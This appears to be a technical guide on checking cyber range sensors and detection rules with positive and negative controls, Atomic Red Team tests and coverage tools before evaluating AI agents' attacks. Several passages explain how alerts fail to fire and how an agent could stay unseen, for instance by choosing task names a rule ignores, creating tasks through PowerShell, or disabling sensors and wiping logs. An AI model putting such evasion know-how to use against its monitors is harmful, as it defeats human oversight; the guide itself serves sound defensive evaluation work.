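# Verifying cyber range sensor coverage with atomic adversary emulation tests

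## How an attack action becomes an alert, and why silence is ambiguous

A cyber range is a simulated network of real or virtual machines on which people test attacks and defences. A typical range imitates a small company, with a few Windows workstations, a file server and a domain controller (the server that checks everyone's password). Human teams have long trained on ranges, and researchers now also use them to measure what AI agents can do. These agents are language models connected to software that runs the commands they write and returns the output. An agent can explore one machine, pick a next step and continue until it reaches a goal such as a protected file.

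During an attack, sensors record activity on the range. A sensor is any component that records or reports activity, and telemetry is its raw records, before anything has judged them suspicious. A detection rule reads telemetry and raises an alert, a notice of possibly malicious activity, when a pattern matches. Some published evaluations of AI agents report whether the attack raised any alerts. The absence of alerts does not by itself show that the agent was stealthy, because a forgotten logging setting would produce the same result.

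### What the sensors can record

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is an agent program on each host that records activity, raises its own alerts, and can block a process or isolate the machine. Network sensors, such as firewalls and intrusion detection systems, record the traffic between machines. For example, *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, guidance that several governments' cyber agencies issued jointly in 2025, lists the creation and modification of scheduled tasks among the EDR records worth collecting. Its much longer list for network devices includes traffic flows, denied connections, logins and configuration changes, but not scheduled tasks. A network sensor may record the connection that carried an attacker's command, but the task itself is created inside the host. The act of creating it crosses the network only when the attacker does so from another machine, so *Remote Scheduled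 Task Creation* (2020), a rule from Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring software, uses both registry and network events.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes security information and event management (SIEM) as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data from across a network. The SIEM is the central store and does not observe activity itself. Analysts search it, and rules run against it on a schedule.

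Even with an EDR product on every host, some actions may go unrecorded. According to the security company Red Canary (2024), no two products collect the same telemetry under the same conditions. Some skip an event if they recently reported a similar one, some stop after a maximum number of records per time window, and some record file or registry changes only in certain places. A tester who repeats an action within the hour may therefore find no second record even though the sensor is working.

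### One action and its place in ATT&CK

The Windows Task Scheduler starts programs at set times or in response to events, such as a user logging on. Software updaters routinely use it. Attackers use it too, because a scheduled task survives a reboot and can run under a privileged account.

Defenders usually name such behaviour with ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces the catalogue to a research programme that began in 2010. It began as an aid to testing how well telemetry and analytics exposed documented attacker behaviour, which staff did by imitating known attackers inside a heavily monitored part of MITRE's corporate network.

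MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines several levels in the ATT&CK catalogue. A tactic is the attacker's reason for acting, such as persistence, which means keeping access to a machine. A technique is how the attacker pursues that goal, such as T1053, Scheduled Task/Job. A sub-technique is a more specific description, such as T1053.005, which covers the Windows Task Scheduler. A procedure is the particular way an adversary has carried out a technique or sub-technique in a real attack. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019) lists many procedures. In one, a downloader used by the group APT3 ran the Windows command `schtasks` to create a task called "mysc", which started a program at every logon. As of October 2026, the part of the catalogue that covers company networks holds 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

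In sensor tests, an implementation is one behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique, whether or not anyone has seen an attacker use it. The `schtasks` command is one implementation of T1053.005, and the graphical Task Scheduler is another. Attackers have also used programming libraries and Windows Management Instrumentation, an interface for administering machines. All of these create a scheduled task, but they do not all leave the same records. This is why Strom and colleagues ask anyone who claims to "cover" a technique to explain which procedures they mean.

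### From the task to the analyst

Suppose the agent controls a workstation and uses `schtasks` to create a task that will start its program at each logon. Windows has an event for this, number 4698. According to Microsoft's *4698(S): A scheduled task was created*, the record contains the account that requested the task, the task's name and its full definition, including the command it will run. In Microsoft's sample record, the account is "dadmin", the task is "StartListener" and the command is listener.exe.

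Windows logs event 4698, which records the creation of a scheduled task, only if someone has turned on the relevant audit setting. Microsoft's *Audit Other Object Access Events* recommends the setting for domain controllers, servers and workstations, and rates the volume of events as low. However, an older edition of the page gives the default for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 as "Not configured". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Windows event logging and forwarding* says more generally that default Windows settings log only a subset of the events an investigator would want. Other sensors may fill the gap. MITRE's *Detection of Suspicious Scheduled Task Creation and Execution on Windows* (2025) pairs event 4698 with records from Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that logs new processes, new files and registry changes, but someone has to install Sysmon first.

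Once an event is recorded, it has to stay in the log until someone checks it. The default Windows Security log holds 20 MB, and new events overwrite old ones once it is full. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends 2 GB. On a busy host with a small log, the events from a test run may be overwritten before an evaluator looks for them a few days later.

A forwarder then sends the record to a collection server and on to the SIEM. Windows has a built-in forwarding service, which administrators configure with filters, called subscriptions, that determine which events leave the host. If a filter omits a type of event, those events never reach the server, and no error appears. The service also needs permission to read the Security log, and that permission takes effect only after someone restarts a Windows service or the whole machine. Until then, the host sends no Security or Sysmon events.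 It logs an error about this, but it may still send other events and so appear healthy to anyone who doesn't check that log. Logs from whole machines can also be missing. In *You Can't Detect What You Can't See*, Mitropoulos, a security practitioner, recalls a client in Germany that blamed his team for failing to detect certain activity, although the client had never forwarded the logs from the affected systems.

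When a record arrives, the SIEM parses its text into named fields. Two sources may use different names for the same field, such as "src_ip" and "sourceAddress", and a rule written for one name will miss records that use the other. Clocks in different time zones cause similar trouble. The SIEM may also leave a field unparsed. According to a comment in the code of Elastic's *A scheduled task was created*, a ready-made rule for this action, the SIEM does not parse the task's content in event 4698. The command, which is the most revealing part of the record, is therefore unavailable to the rule as a separate field, so the rule uses the account and the task name instead.

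That rule runs every five minutes over the last nine minutes of data. If a rule like this searches by event time rather than arrival time, a record that takes ten minutes to reach the SIEM falls outside every search. The rule raises at most 100 alerts per run. To reduce noise, it excludes tasks created by the computer's own account, which could exempt an attacker who already has system-level control. It also excludes a list of familiar task names, including any task in the Mozilla folder whose name begins "Firefox Default Browser Agent". MITRE records that the StrifeWater malware created a task with such a name. Another published copy of the rule, Elastic's *A scheduled task was created* (2022), has a shorter list without the Firefox entry, so the same action could raise an alert under one version and not the other.

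Finally, a person has to read the alert. Elastic gives this one a severity of "low", which is sensible because installing ordinary software also creates tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of alert fatigue, in which analysts who face many false positives miss real events or get to them late.

### Three findings behind one word

All these failures result in no alert, but they leave different evidence, so an evaluator can often tell them apart by checking the host and the SIEM.

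| Where the path breaks | What remains afterwards | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Audit setting off, no other host sensor | The task on the host, but no record of its creation | No telemetry |
| Forwarder not sending | Event 4698 in the host's own log, until newer events overwrite it | No telemetry in the SIEM |
| Field not parsed | The record in the SIEM, with the command buried in its text | Telemetry without an alert |
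| Rule excludes the event or runs too early | A complete record in the SIEM | Telemetry without an alert |
| Nobody opens the alert | The alert, with its time, in a queue | An alert nobody acted on |

If there was no telemetry, the run says nothing about the agent's stealth. The clumsiest possible attacker would have got the same result.

Telemetry without an alert is harder to interpret, because it is sometimes what the defenders intended. Strom and colleagues give the example of `ipconfig`, a command that displays a machine's network settings. Attackers run it to learn about the network, but support staff also run it routinely, so an alert on each use would be excessive, and a stored record that someone can consult later may be enough coverage. An agent that runs `ipconfig` without raising an alert has not evaded the sensors if they recorded the command.

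If an alert appeared and nobody acted on it, the sensors and the rule worked. The fault lies with staffing or priorities, and on a range there may be no defender on duty at all. Calling the agent "undetected" in that case is wrong, although "unopposed" would be fair.

An action is truly stealthy only when the sensors would have reported its ordinary form and the agent evaded them by doing it differently, for example by using a task name that the rule ignores. An agent might also switch the sensors off or wipe their logs. ATT&CK has separated the two since April 2026, when it split its "Defense Evasion" tactic into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Sabotage of this kind also means that the agent caused the silence, but the sabotage itself tends to generate events. Windows, for instance, records an event when the audit log is cleared, though whether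 anyone receives it depends on the same chain of forwarding, parsing and rules.

### Positive and negative controls

Querying the logs can't always show why a computer is silent. WA SOC's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, includes a query that counts how many computers reported event 4698 in the past week. A computer missing from the count may have its audit setting off, or may just have had no new scheduled tasks that week. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a related mistake, in which a team gets no report because a query failed and assumes there was nothing to report.

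Laboratories solved the equivalent problem long ago with controls. A technician who tests blood samples for a virus runs two extra samples through the same procedure. One, the positive control, is known to contain the virus. If it comes back negative, the procedure has failed, perhaps because a reagent has gone off, and the technician cannot trust the other negatives in the batch. The other, the negative control, is known to be clean. If it comes back positive, something is contaminating the results, and the positives are in doubt.

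On a cyber range, the positive control is a known attack action that a tester runs to check that the sensors report it. The tester creates a harmless scheduled task on the same workstation the agent used, notes the time, and traces the record from the host's log to the alert queue. Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of short scripted attack actions, supplies many suitable controls. If the control raises an alert and the agent's task did not, stealth becomes a serious possible explanation. If neither raises an alert, the missing alert for the agent's task is very weak evidence of stealth. Running the control both before and after the agent's attack helps because a sensor can fail partway through, whether or not the agent caused the failure.

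The negative control is ordinary activity, such as installing an office program or letting an updater schedule its next check. If this sets off the same alert, the alert shows only that someone created a scheduled task, and a defender on a real network would have to work out which tasks were the agent's. This problem is easy to overlook in a range without simulated office workers, where there is so little ordinary activity that almost every alert comes from the attack and even a poor rule looks precise.

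An example from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scheduled Task/Job* shows why a tester wants both positive and negative controls. The first rule in the example matches the program name `schtasks.exe` and the option `/create`. A positive control that uses `schtasks` would pass, but only for that implementation, because the rule misses an attacker who renames a copy of the program or creates the task without starting `schtasks.exe`. The Center then tries a rule that detects the file Windows writes to its Tasks folder however the task is created. That rule should pass the positive control for every implementation, but it also produces many false positives, which a negative control would reveal within minutes.

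## Coverage inferred from rules and log inventories, without running an attack

Running controls takes time on a working range, so teams often base claims about coverage on the number of detection rules they have for each ATT&CK technique, or on a list of the logs they collect and what those logs could show. They can do both before the range is built.

### Counting rules by technique

Most published detection rules carry labels that link them to ATT&CK. Sigma, an open rule format that other products convert into their own query languages, stores these labels as tags. For example, `attack.t1059.001` means the use of PowerShell. Timescale, a database company, hosts the documentation for a tool that reads the tags from a set of rules and exports a heatmap, which is the ATT&CK matrix with each technique that has a rule coloured in. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) tabulates coverage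 counts for four public rule collections.

Many organisations treat such counts as a measure of security. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam et al., 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge the products they had deployed. Staff at a cyber-risk company told Virkud and colleagues that customers read 90% coverage as "90% secure".

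To test how informative the percentages are, Virkud and colleagues took a snapshot in October 2022 of the rules in three commercial products: Carbon Black (867 rules), Splunk (911) and Elastic (473). They added 2,195 rules from Sigma's community repository and compared all the rules' tags with the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. They left out sub-techniques because the vendors seldom tagged them. Their count therefore treats T1053 as covered whether a rule is for scheduled jobs on Linux or for the Windows Task Scheduler.

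Carbon Black had at least one rule for 55% of the techniques, Splunk for 52%, Elastic for 48% and Sigma for 79%. However, Sigma's rules come from many contributors, and Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026) later noted that nobody had a systematic understanding of how the community develops or vets them.

A two-colour heatmap colours a technique the same way whether it has one rule or many. About a tenth of the techniques in each commercial product had exactly one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for T1218, in which an attacker runs code through a trusted system program.

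The percentages also depend on which rules a team would act on. Splunk and Elastic give each rule a risk score, and when Virkud and colleagues kept only the high-risk rules, coverage fell from 52% to 25% for Splunk and from 48% to 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black has no risk score, and filtering its rules by severity instead lowered coverage only to 46%. Each vendor sets its own scores, so the drops are not comparable between products. The filter also removes rules that matter on a range. Elastic's rule for new scheduled tasks, which has "low" severity, is the sort of rule it would remove.

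Full coverage would not be a sensible goal. For 53 of the 191 techniques, none of the three commercial products had a rule. Three researchers read ATT&CK's descriptions of those techniques to look for reasons. The suggested detection methods for 21 of them were ineffective, often because they would produce too many false positives. Another 13 targeted systems other than hosts, and 8, such as searching a company's social media for information about its staff, took place on third-party platforms, where no sensor inside the company would detect them.

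According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, the security vendor CardinalOps found that companies' SIEMs miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK techniques. Some of the missed techniques must be ones that no endpoint rule could usefully detect.

### When two products label the same attack differently

The commercial products often gave the same threat different technique labels. Virkud and colleagues searched the rule descriptions for named threats, such as malware families, software vulnerabilities and hacking groups, and found 37 that appeared in the descriptions of at least two products. No two products shared a technique label for 19 of these threats, and the products agreed completely on only one.

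Some of this disagreement is expected, because a group such as FIN7 does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. But the labels also differed where the rules covered the same behaviour. Elastic and Splunk each have a rule for suspicious uses of `nslookup`, a command that looks up internet addresses, and the two rules differ by only one command-line option. Elastic labels its rule T1071, a technique for communicating with a compromised machine, while Splunk uses T1048, a technique for stealing data. Both labels are reasonable, and the same command would usually trigger both rules, but each rule fills a different square on the heatmap.

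A square may therefore be empty even though a working rule exists. Two products can also both fill a square without detecting the same attacks, which is more dangerous for anyone evaluating an AI agent. Virkud and colleagues ran no attacks, so they infer this from the rules and labels. The inference is sound because one technique covers many procedures.

 

NetSPI, a company that tests clients' security by attacking it, raises the same objection to vendors who advertise perfect scores in public product evaluations. The evaluators try one procedure, and the vendors present the result as coverage of the entire technique.

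### Scoring the logs with DeTT&CT

A team can also start from its logs. ATT&CK has long listed the kinds of data that could reveal each technique, so a team that knows which data it collects can work out which techniques it might see. The best-known tool for this is DeTT&CT, which Marcus Bakker and Ruben Bouman created at the Dutch bank Rabobank. It helps defenders record their log sources, what those sources make visible and what their rules detect (Bakker, *DeTT&CT*, 2019).

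DeTT&CT's *How to use the framework* keeps these three things apart:

- Data quality describes a log source. DeTT&CT's *Data quality* lists five aspects to score: whether all the relevant devices supply the log, whether its fields are complete, how promptly it arrives, how consistent its format is, and how long the team keeps it.
- Visibility describes a technique, on a scale from 0 to 4. It expresses whether the team has enough data, of good enough quality, to see traces of the technique.
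- Detection also describes a technique, on a scale from −1 to 5, and concerns the rules that the team has built on that data.

Scoring visibility and detection separately distinguishes telemetry from alerts. In a hypothetical example from DeTT&CT, a team connects its internal DNS logs to the SIEM on 22 September 2021 and gains a visibility score of 2 for attackers who communicate through DNS. It has no detection until 6 October, when it finishes a rule and records a detection score of 4. During those two weeks, an analyst could have found the attacker's traffic by searching, but no alert would have appeared. A team can also score workstations and servers differently, which matters on a range where only some machines have an EDR agent.

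The tool bases its first visibility score for a technique on how many of the kinds of data ATT&CK lists for detecting it are collected. NVISO's *DeTT&CT* (2022), a tutorial from a security company, uses the example of a network that collects data on process creation, command execution, the creation of Windows Registry keys, and network traffic flow. ATT&CK lists three kinds of data for detecting an attacker who uses a Windows logon script to start a program at logon, and the example network collects all three. For a logon script that the attacker assigns over the network, ATT&CK lists four. The example network collects two of these but lacks records of changes to files and to Active Directory, the database of a company's accounts and machines, so DeTT&CT puts this second technique in the 26–50% band.

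That figure doesn't measure the chance of seeing the attack, because the two missing sources might be the only ones that distinguish the attack from an ordinary logon, or the two available ones might be enough. Users of DeTT&CT are meant to correct the rough scores by hand for such reasons, and because a team may see a technique through a source that ATT&CK doesn't list. They enter detection scores by hand from the start. Bakker calls the map that the tool draws from a log inventory "potential visibility coverage".

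Inferred coverage also depends heavily on how carefully the analyst fills in the inventory. According to NVISO, marking a source as enabled sets all its quality scores to 1 until somebody changes them. Black Lantern Security's *Mapping Windows Audit Log Settings to MITRE Data Sources for Rabobank-CDC DeTT&CT* notes that the tool does not connect its data sources to particular Windows event logs, so the analyst has to do that. If an analyst ticks "Scheduled Job Creation" because the SIEM receives Windows logs in general, without checking the audit setting for event 4698, the map will show coverage even though the SIEM may receive no such events.

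ATT&CK, the catalogue behind the scores, also changes. DeTT&CT's guide lists 206 techniques that records of process creation could help reveal, while TrustedSec, a security consultancy, gives 452 for the same kind of record. The two lists probably come from different editions of ATT&CK, and a team's potential visibility could change between them even if its sensors stayed the same. In October 2025, MITRE retired ATT&CK's data sources as a category and replaced the old detection advice with "detection strategies" and "analytics", which describe in more detail how to find a behaviour.

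Checking an inventory against the telemetry can make it less dependent on declarations. The tool in Timescale's *Visibility and Data Sources* checks which of the fields that the rules refer to have appeared in the telemetry. A data source scores 0 if none of these fields has appeared, at most 2 if up to half have, and 4 if all have. This would expose a source that someone had marked as available but never connected. But the tool scores each data source as a whole, so one well-configured workstation could supply every field while the machine next to it sends nothing.

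### Counting implementations instead of techniques

In September 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of MITRE, published a more demanding way to measure coverage as part of its Summiting the Pyramid project, whose participants include Microsoft and CrowdStrike. Feffer (2026) argues in *Beyond the Heatmap* that two organisations can show the same green square on a heatmap but have very different capabilities. The proposed replacement measures both how much of a technique the rules can observe and how good the underlying signals are.

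The first part is a count of implementations. For a scheduled task, Feffer's examples include `schtasks.exe`, PowerShell, an XML task definition and direct changes to the Registry. Changing only the task's name does not create a new implementation.

Implementation coverage is the fraction of a technique's known implementations that a set of rules can observe. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules can observe two, coverage is 2/8. Adding another rule that observes one of the same two would increase a simple count of rules but leave coverage at 2/8.

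The denominator comes from a catalogue of technique implementations. To build it, the Center combined ATT&CK's descriptions and examples with the scripted tests in Atomic Red Team, then used a language model to break this material into steps. Each entry lists an implementation's steps and the system interactions it requires, using the same vocabulary for every technique.

The Center's Detection Coverage Calculator then works through a set of Sigma rules:

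1. It reads each rule and extracts the ATT&CK labels, the detection logic and the telemetry that the logic needs.
2. It compares that telemetry with a list of which events and fields can record each system interaction. The list covers Sysmon and the Windows Security log.
3. It works out which implementations in the catalogue the rules can observe.
4. It looks up quality scores for the fields that the rules use, and writes everything to a spreadsheet.

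The fraction is an improvement on a coloured square, but it has weaknesses. It gives a common implementation the same weight as a rare one. It also depends on how the language model separated the implementations, since splitting one entry in two would turn 2/8 into 2/9 or 3/9. The catalogue holds only methods that someone has already written down, so an AI agent that combined familiar tools in an unfamiliar way could be using a method that isn't listed.

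### Robustness and precision

The quality scores measure robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or manipulate the signal a rule relies on. Precision is how well the signal separates malicious activity from ordinary activity.

An earlier edition, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025), sorts signals into five levels of robustness. The lowest level holds short-lived values that the attacker chooses, such as a task name. The second holds signals that depend on a tool the attacker brought, and the third holds signals that depend on a tool already on the machine, such as `schtasks.exe`. The fourth holds signals that some implementations of the technique can't avoid. The fifth holds signals that no implementation can avoid, which the Center calls choke points.

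Choke points are hard to find. The Center's earlier rule for the file that Windows writes to its Tasks folder may not target one, because Feffer's list includes tasks that an attacker creates by modifying the Registry directly. Someone would have to run that implementation to learn whether the file still appears.

Robustness and precision often conflict. The Tasks-folder rule is hard to avoid but noisy, while a rule that matches one known malicious task name is precise but easy to evade. An evaluator needs both scores to interpret the absence of an alert. An agent that evaded a fragile rule may have done so just by choosing its own file name.

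The calculator takes its scores from a standard dictionary, so analysts do not have to judge every rule by hand. However, the scores are general, while how often a signal appears during ordinary work depends on the network.

A companion piece, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, examines 144 Sigma rules for Windows Security logs and concludes that their ATT&CK labels alone are not enough to judge the depth or quality of their coverage. This supports Virkud and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion using older rules and a different method. Both studies assess only what the rules could detect if they received the right records.

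### Whether the rule's log exists on this range

A Sigma rule names the log it needs only in general terms, such as "process creation on Windows", and software translates this into the log that a particular system has. Velociraptor's *Detection Engineering* (2024), the documentation of a tool for investigating computers, warns that these loose definitions cause inaccuracies and compatibility problems. In its example, "process creation" becomes event 4688 in the Windows Security log, but on another system it becomes the records of an EDR agent.

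Security Onion's *Sigma Logsource Coverage* shows how much can depend on this step. Security Onion is a free platform for monitoring networks and hosts, so it is a plausible choice for a range. Its documentation lists what each group of Sigma rules, as of mid-2026, needs before it can fire.

| What the rules read | Rules imported by default | Rules in the full set | What has to be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
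| Process creation on Windows | 732 | 1,297 | The standard agent |
| Text of PowerShell scripts | 57 | 146 | A Windows logging setting on each machine |
| One process opening another | 18 | 24 | Sysmon |
| About 30 minor Windows logs, including the Task Scheduler's | about 41 | about 76 | Each log added to the agent's policy, and sometimes a Windows feature |
| Azure cloud logs | 51 | 123 | A connection to Azure and custom field mappings |

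The largest group of rules works as soon as the agent is running, but the exceptions cover activity that matters to attackers. None of the rules for one process opening another will fire without Sysmon, including those that detect an attacker reading passwords from Windows' memory. They would still count towards a heatmap, and a rule calculator that assumes Sysmon is installed would count them too.

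Collecting the right log is not always enough. Security Onion collects Windows' own log for Windows Management Instrumentation by default, but rules that use Sysmon's field names will not match anything in it. If Sysmon is installed, a rule may instead fire on unrelated activity, because the translation drops the detail that identifies the type of event for some Sysmon logs.

Other evidence suggests that such failures are also common outside ranges. Hanley (2026), in *KQL Detection of the Week*, reviewed 22 rules for Microsoft's security products and found that more than half relied on a field or type of record that might not exist in a given network. One rule, meant to detect the theft of Telegram sessions, needed file-read records that the product did not supply. Such a rule never matches but produces no error. Mitropoulos, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, describes an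 analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes. The logs were arriving and the search ran normally, but those logs do not contain file hashes.

CardinalOps reported that an average of 13% of rules in actual use could never fire, and blamed misconfigured data sources and missing fields, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) describes research on 14,652 detections, which found that 47% needed fixing. "Needed fixing" may include rules that work badly as well as rules that don't work, which could explain much of the difference between the two figures. An evaluator can't use either figure to identify which rules are broken on a particular range.

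### What a range builder can use it for

Documents are much better at revealing a missing sensor than at confirming that a sensor works. If the plan for a range includes no source that could record a new scheduled task, the builder can tell without running an attack that scheduled tasks will go unrecorded, and can add Sysmon or change the audit settings before the first test, when changes are easy. A missing label is weaker evidence of a gap, since a rule under another label may catch the same behaviour, as the two `nslookup` rules did.

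The analysis is also easy to repeat. The Detection Coverage Calculator reads rules from a GitHub repository, so a team can run it after every change and see whether someone has removed the only rule for an implementation. Doing the same with live attacks would mean resetting machines and waiting for logs each time.

The positive entries need more caution. Suppose the rule file has a scheduled-task rule, the inventory lists Windows Security logs, and the calculator shows that the rule can observe `schtasks.exe`. All three can be correct even if one workstation has its audit setting off or forwards its logs to a server that discards them. Cunningham (2026), of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, asks defenders to try the Center's scoring guidance on one or two techniques and then watch how false positives and missed detections change in their own environment. The equivalent check for the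 workstation is a positive control.

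## Single-technique tests with Atomic Red Team

Testers can take positive controls from Atomic Red Team, which is quicker than writing one from scratch for every technique on a range. Each script in the library, called an atomic test, carries out one implementation of one ATT&CK technique.

### The library and its test files

Red Canary started the library. Its first files appeared on GitHub in October 2017 (Donohue, *Invoke-Atomic leaves the nest*), and hundreds of people have contributed since (Hagen, *Explore the new Atomic Red Team website*). There are tests for Windows, macOS, Linux and cloud services, and Red Canary's *Test your endpoint and identity security with open source tools* gives a running time of under five minutes each. An undated copy of the project's front page, Red Canary's *Atomic Red Team*, gives a total of 1,790 tests. Sudhan and Hagen's April 2026 slides, *Supercharging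 Atomic Red Team with AI*, give "1,500+".

*Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025) reports that the tests cover 14 of ATT&CK's 15 tactics, all but Resource Development, in which attackers prepare their own servers and accounts before an attack. This gap hardly matters on a range, because sensors inside a company would not detect that activity anyway. Individual techniques can also lack a test. According to Red Canary's *Atomic Newsletter* (2026), the project's website has shown since early 2026 which techniques lack a test and when each test was last updated.

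Contributors write the tests in YAML, a structured text format that people and programs can both read. Atomic Red Team's *T1053.005*, the file for Windows scheduled tasks, holds 12 tests. The second, "Scheduled task Local", is about as simple as they get:

| Part of the file | Content in this test |
|---|---|
| Technique | T1053.005 |
| Identifier | A long code beginning 42f53695 |
| Platform | Windows |
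| Inputs | The program that the task will start (default `cmd.exe`) and the time (default 20:10) |
| Prerequisites | None |
| Executor | The Windows command prompt, without administrator rights |
| Command | `SCHTASKS /Create /SC ONCE /TN spawn /TR #{task_command} /ST #{time}` |
| Cleanup | Delete the task called "spawn" |

The executor is the program that runs the command, and the inputs replace the two expressions in curly brackets. The identifier is a safer label than the test's number, which can change when people add or remove tests.

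Testers should read the command as well as the description, because the two can disagree. The script for the fourth test in the file creates a task that starts the calculator at the next logon, but the test is described as creating one that starts `cmd.exe` at 20:10. A tester who based the expected record on the description would search the logs for the wrong program. The third test, "Scheduled task Remote", is supposed to create a task on another machine, but its default target is "localhost", the machine it runs on. With the defaults, a tester could not use it to check whether a network sensor detects remote task creation.

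### What Invoke-Atomic automates

For about a year, people mostly ran the tests by hand. In September 2018 contributors began writing Invoke-Atomic, a PowerShell program that runs them, and in February 2020 it became a separate project. To run the test in the table, a tester types `Invoke-AtomicTest T1053.005 -TestNumbers 2`. The program also works on macOS and Linux with PowerShell installed.

According to Donohue, it can also check whether a machine has the tools a test needs and install any that are missing. It can replace the default inputs, run tests on other machines through PowerShell remote sessions, and run the cleanup commands afterwards. It stops waiting for a test that hangs (after 120 seconds by default, according to an early version of the documentation), and it writes the details of each run to a CSV file that a tester can compare with the sensors' records.

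According to the same early documentation from Atomic Red Team, the program writes to the CSV file only when it runs the attack commands, not when it installs prerequisites or cleans up. Both of these steps can produce telemetry. Downloading an attack tool may well set off an alert before the test begins, and deleting a scheduled task has its own Windows event. A tester who wants to explain every record in the SIEM has to note separately when setup and cleanup ran.

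Invoke-Atomic can show that a command ran at 14:03 on a certain workstation, but it does not query the sensors. A person or another program still has to check what the sensors recorded.

### What to do before the AI run

The following order suits a range made of virtual machines, where the builder can save a machine's state as a snapshot and restore it later.

1. **Choose tests from the expected attack paths.** The builder usually knows the routes to the goal. If one route involves stealing a password on a workstation and then creating a task on the file server, the tester needs a test for each of these actions, on the machine where the action would happen. A scheduled-task test on the workstation shows nothing about the file server's audit settings.

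2. **Write down the expected record and alert.** Red Canary's *Scheduled Task* gives a good model. Its harmless test creates a task that writes the date to a file every three minutes. The page lists what should follow: a `schtasks.exe` process starts, a Windows service process writes a file to the Tasks folder, and when the task runs, the same kind of service process starts `cmd.exe`. Event 106 should also appear in the Task Scheduler's own log, and event 4698 in the Security log if the audit setting is on. The tester adds the name of the rule that should fire, or notes that none should.

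3. **Check that the sensors are running, then take a snapshot.** The documentation of *go-atomicredteam*, another program for running the tests, recommends a test machine that resembles the real ones and already has its log collection or EDR in place. On a range, the obvious choice is the machine that the agent will attack.

4. **Run the test under a realistic account.** Many rules ignore Windows' own system accounts. If the tester runs everything as SYSTEM for convenience, a working rule may stay silent and look broken.

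5. **Confirm that the action succeeded without relying on the sensor under test.** For a scheduled task, `schtasks /query` lists the tasks on the machine. If the tester takes event 4698 as the proof of success, its absence could mean either that the test failed or that the log did.

6. **Query each sensor separately.** The tester follows the record from the host's own log to the SIEM and the alert queue, and allows for late arrivals.

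7. **Export the logs, clean up and restore the snapshot.** Restoring a machine also removes the logs it stored locally, so the export has to come first.

8. **Repeat.** The tester moves on to other implementations and other machines, and runs a few of the same tests again after the AI agent has finished.

Step 2 is easy to skip but worth doing. A busy Windows machine produces records constantly, so a tester who looks for evidence only after the test will usually find a record from about the right minute, whether or not the test caused it.

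### Tests that failed or that a product blocked

An atomic test can end without carrying out the attack. Donohue gives the example of a test that uses ProcDump, a Microsoft tool, to copy passwords from Windows' memory. On a machine without ProcDump, the test fails. The sensors then have no theft to record, so a tester who enters "not detected" wrongly reports a gap in coverage.

The program that runs the tests does not always make such a failure obvious. Cryton is a tool from Masaryk University for running attack scenarios. Its documentation page *Atomic Red Team* includes an example in which a Linux test tries to change the permissions on a file that doesn't exist. The command fails with exit code 1, but Cryton reports the result as "ok", apparently because the test script itself ran to the end. A script that counted "ok" results would record this as a successful, undetected attack.

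The problem is milder in Splunk's *Atomic Red Team*, which describes logs the company recorded in December 2020 while running four scheduled-task tests. Each test is marked "Return value unclear". Splunk kept the event 4698 log from the run, so a reader can check it for the four tasks, but if one is missing, the reader can't tell why.

A security product may also block the test, which is a success for the product. The tester should record this as a block, not a missed detection, even if the later records never appear, and note whether the product also raised an alert. If an EDR product stops `schtasks.exe` from starting, Windows will not create the task and so will not log event 4698. The missing event does not show whether the audit setting works, so the tester still needs a run in which the action succeeds, perhaps with the product set to report without blocking.

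Red Canary suggests asking after each test whether a product detected the action, whether one blocked it, and whether it was visible in the logs. Any combination of answers is possible, so a single "detected" column would not show whether the action was blocked or logged.

### One scheduled task, created in two ways

Suppose a workstation sends event 4698 and records of new processes to the SIEM. The SIEM's only rule for scheduled tasks is the Sigma rule *Scheduled Task Creation Via Schtasks.EXE* (Roth, 2019). It raises a low-severity alert when a program whose name ends in `\schtasks.exe` starts with the option `/create`, unless a system account or a certain Microsoft Office program is responsible.

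The tester runs the second test in the library's file, which creates a task called "spawn" with `schtasks`. The process record contains everything the rule matches on, so an alert should appear. The tester then deletes the task and runs the fourth test, which uses PowerShell's own task commands to register a task called "AtomicTask". Windows again creates a scheduled task, but no `schtasks.exe` process starts, so the rule has nothing to match.

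Both tasks should still generate event 4698. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Build a Robust Detection*, Windows logs the event whether someone uses `schtasks.exe`, PowerShell or the graphical Task Scheduler. The second task therefore produces telemetry but no alert.

To close the gap, the tester could add the Sigma rule *Powershell Create Scheduled Task* (frack113, 2021), which searches the text of PowerShell scripts for the names of the task commands. The rule needs Script Block Logging, the Windows setting that stores that text. If the setting is off on this workstation, the rule will never fire there, which the tester would discover by rerunning the fourth test.

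| Record or rule | Task created with `schtasks` | Task created with PowerShell |
|---|---|---|
| Event 4698, with the audit setting on | Recorded | Recorded |
| Records of new processes | `schtasks.exe` with its full command | No `schtasks.exe` |
| Roth's rule | Low-severity alert | No alert |
| frack113's rule, with Script Block Logging on | No alert | Medium-severity alert |

These are predictions from the rules and documentation. The tests are there to find the cells in which the predictions are wrong.

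If an AI agent later created a task with PowerShell on the original range and no alert appeared, the tester could already attribute this to the range, which raises no alert for that implementation no matter who uses it.

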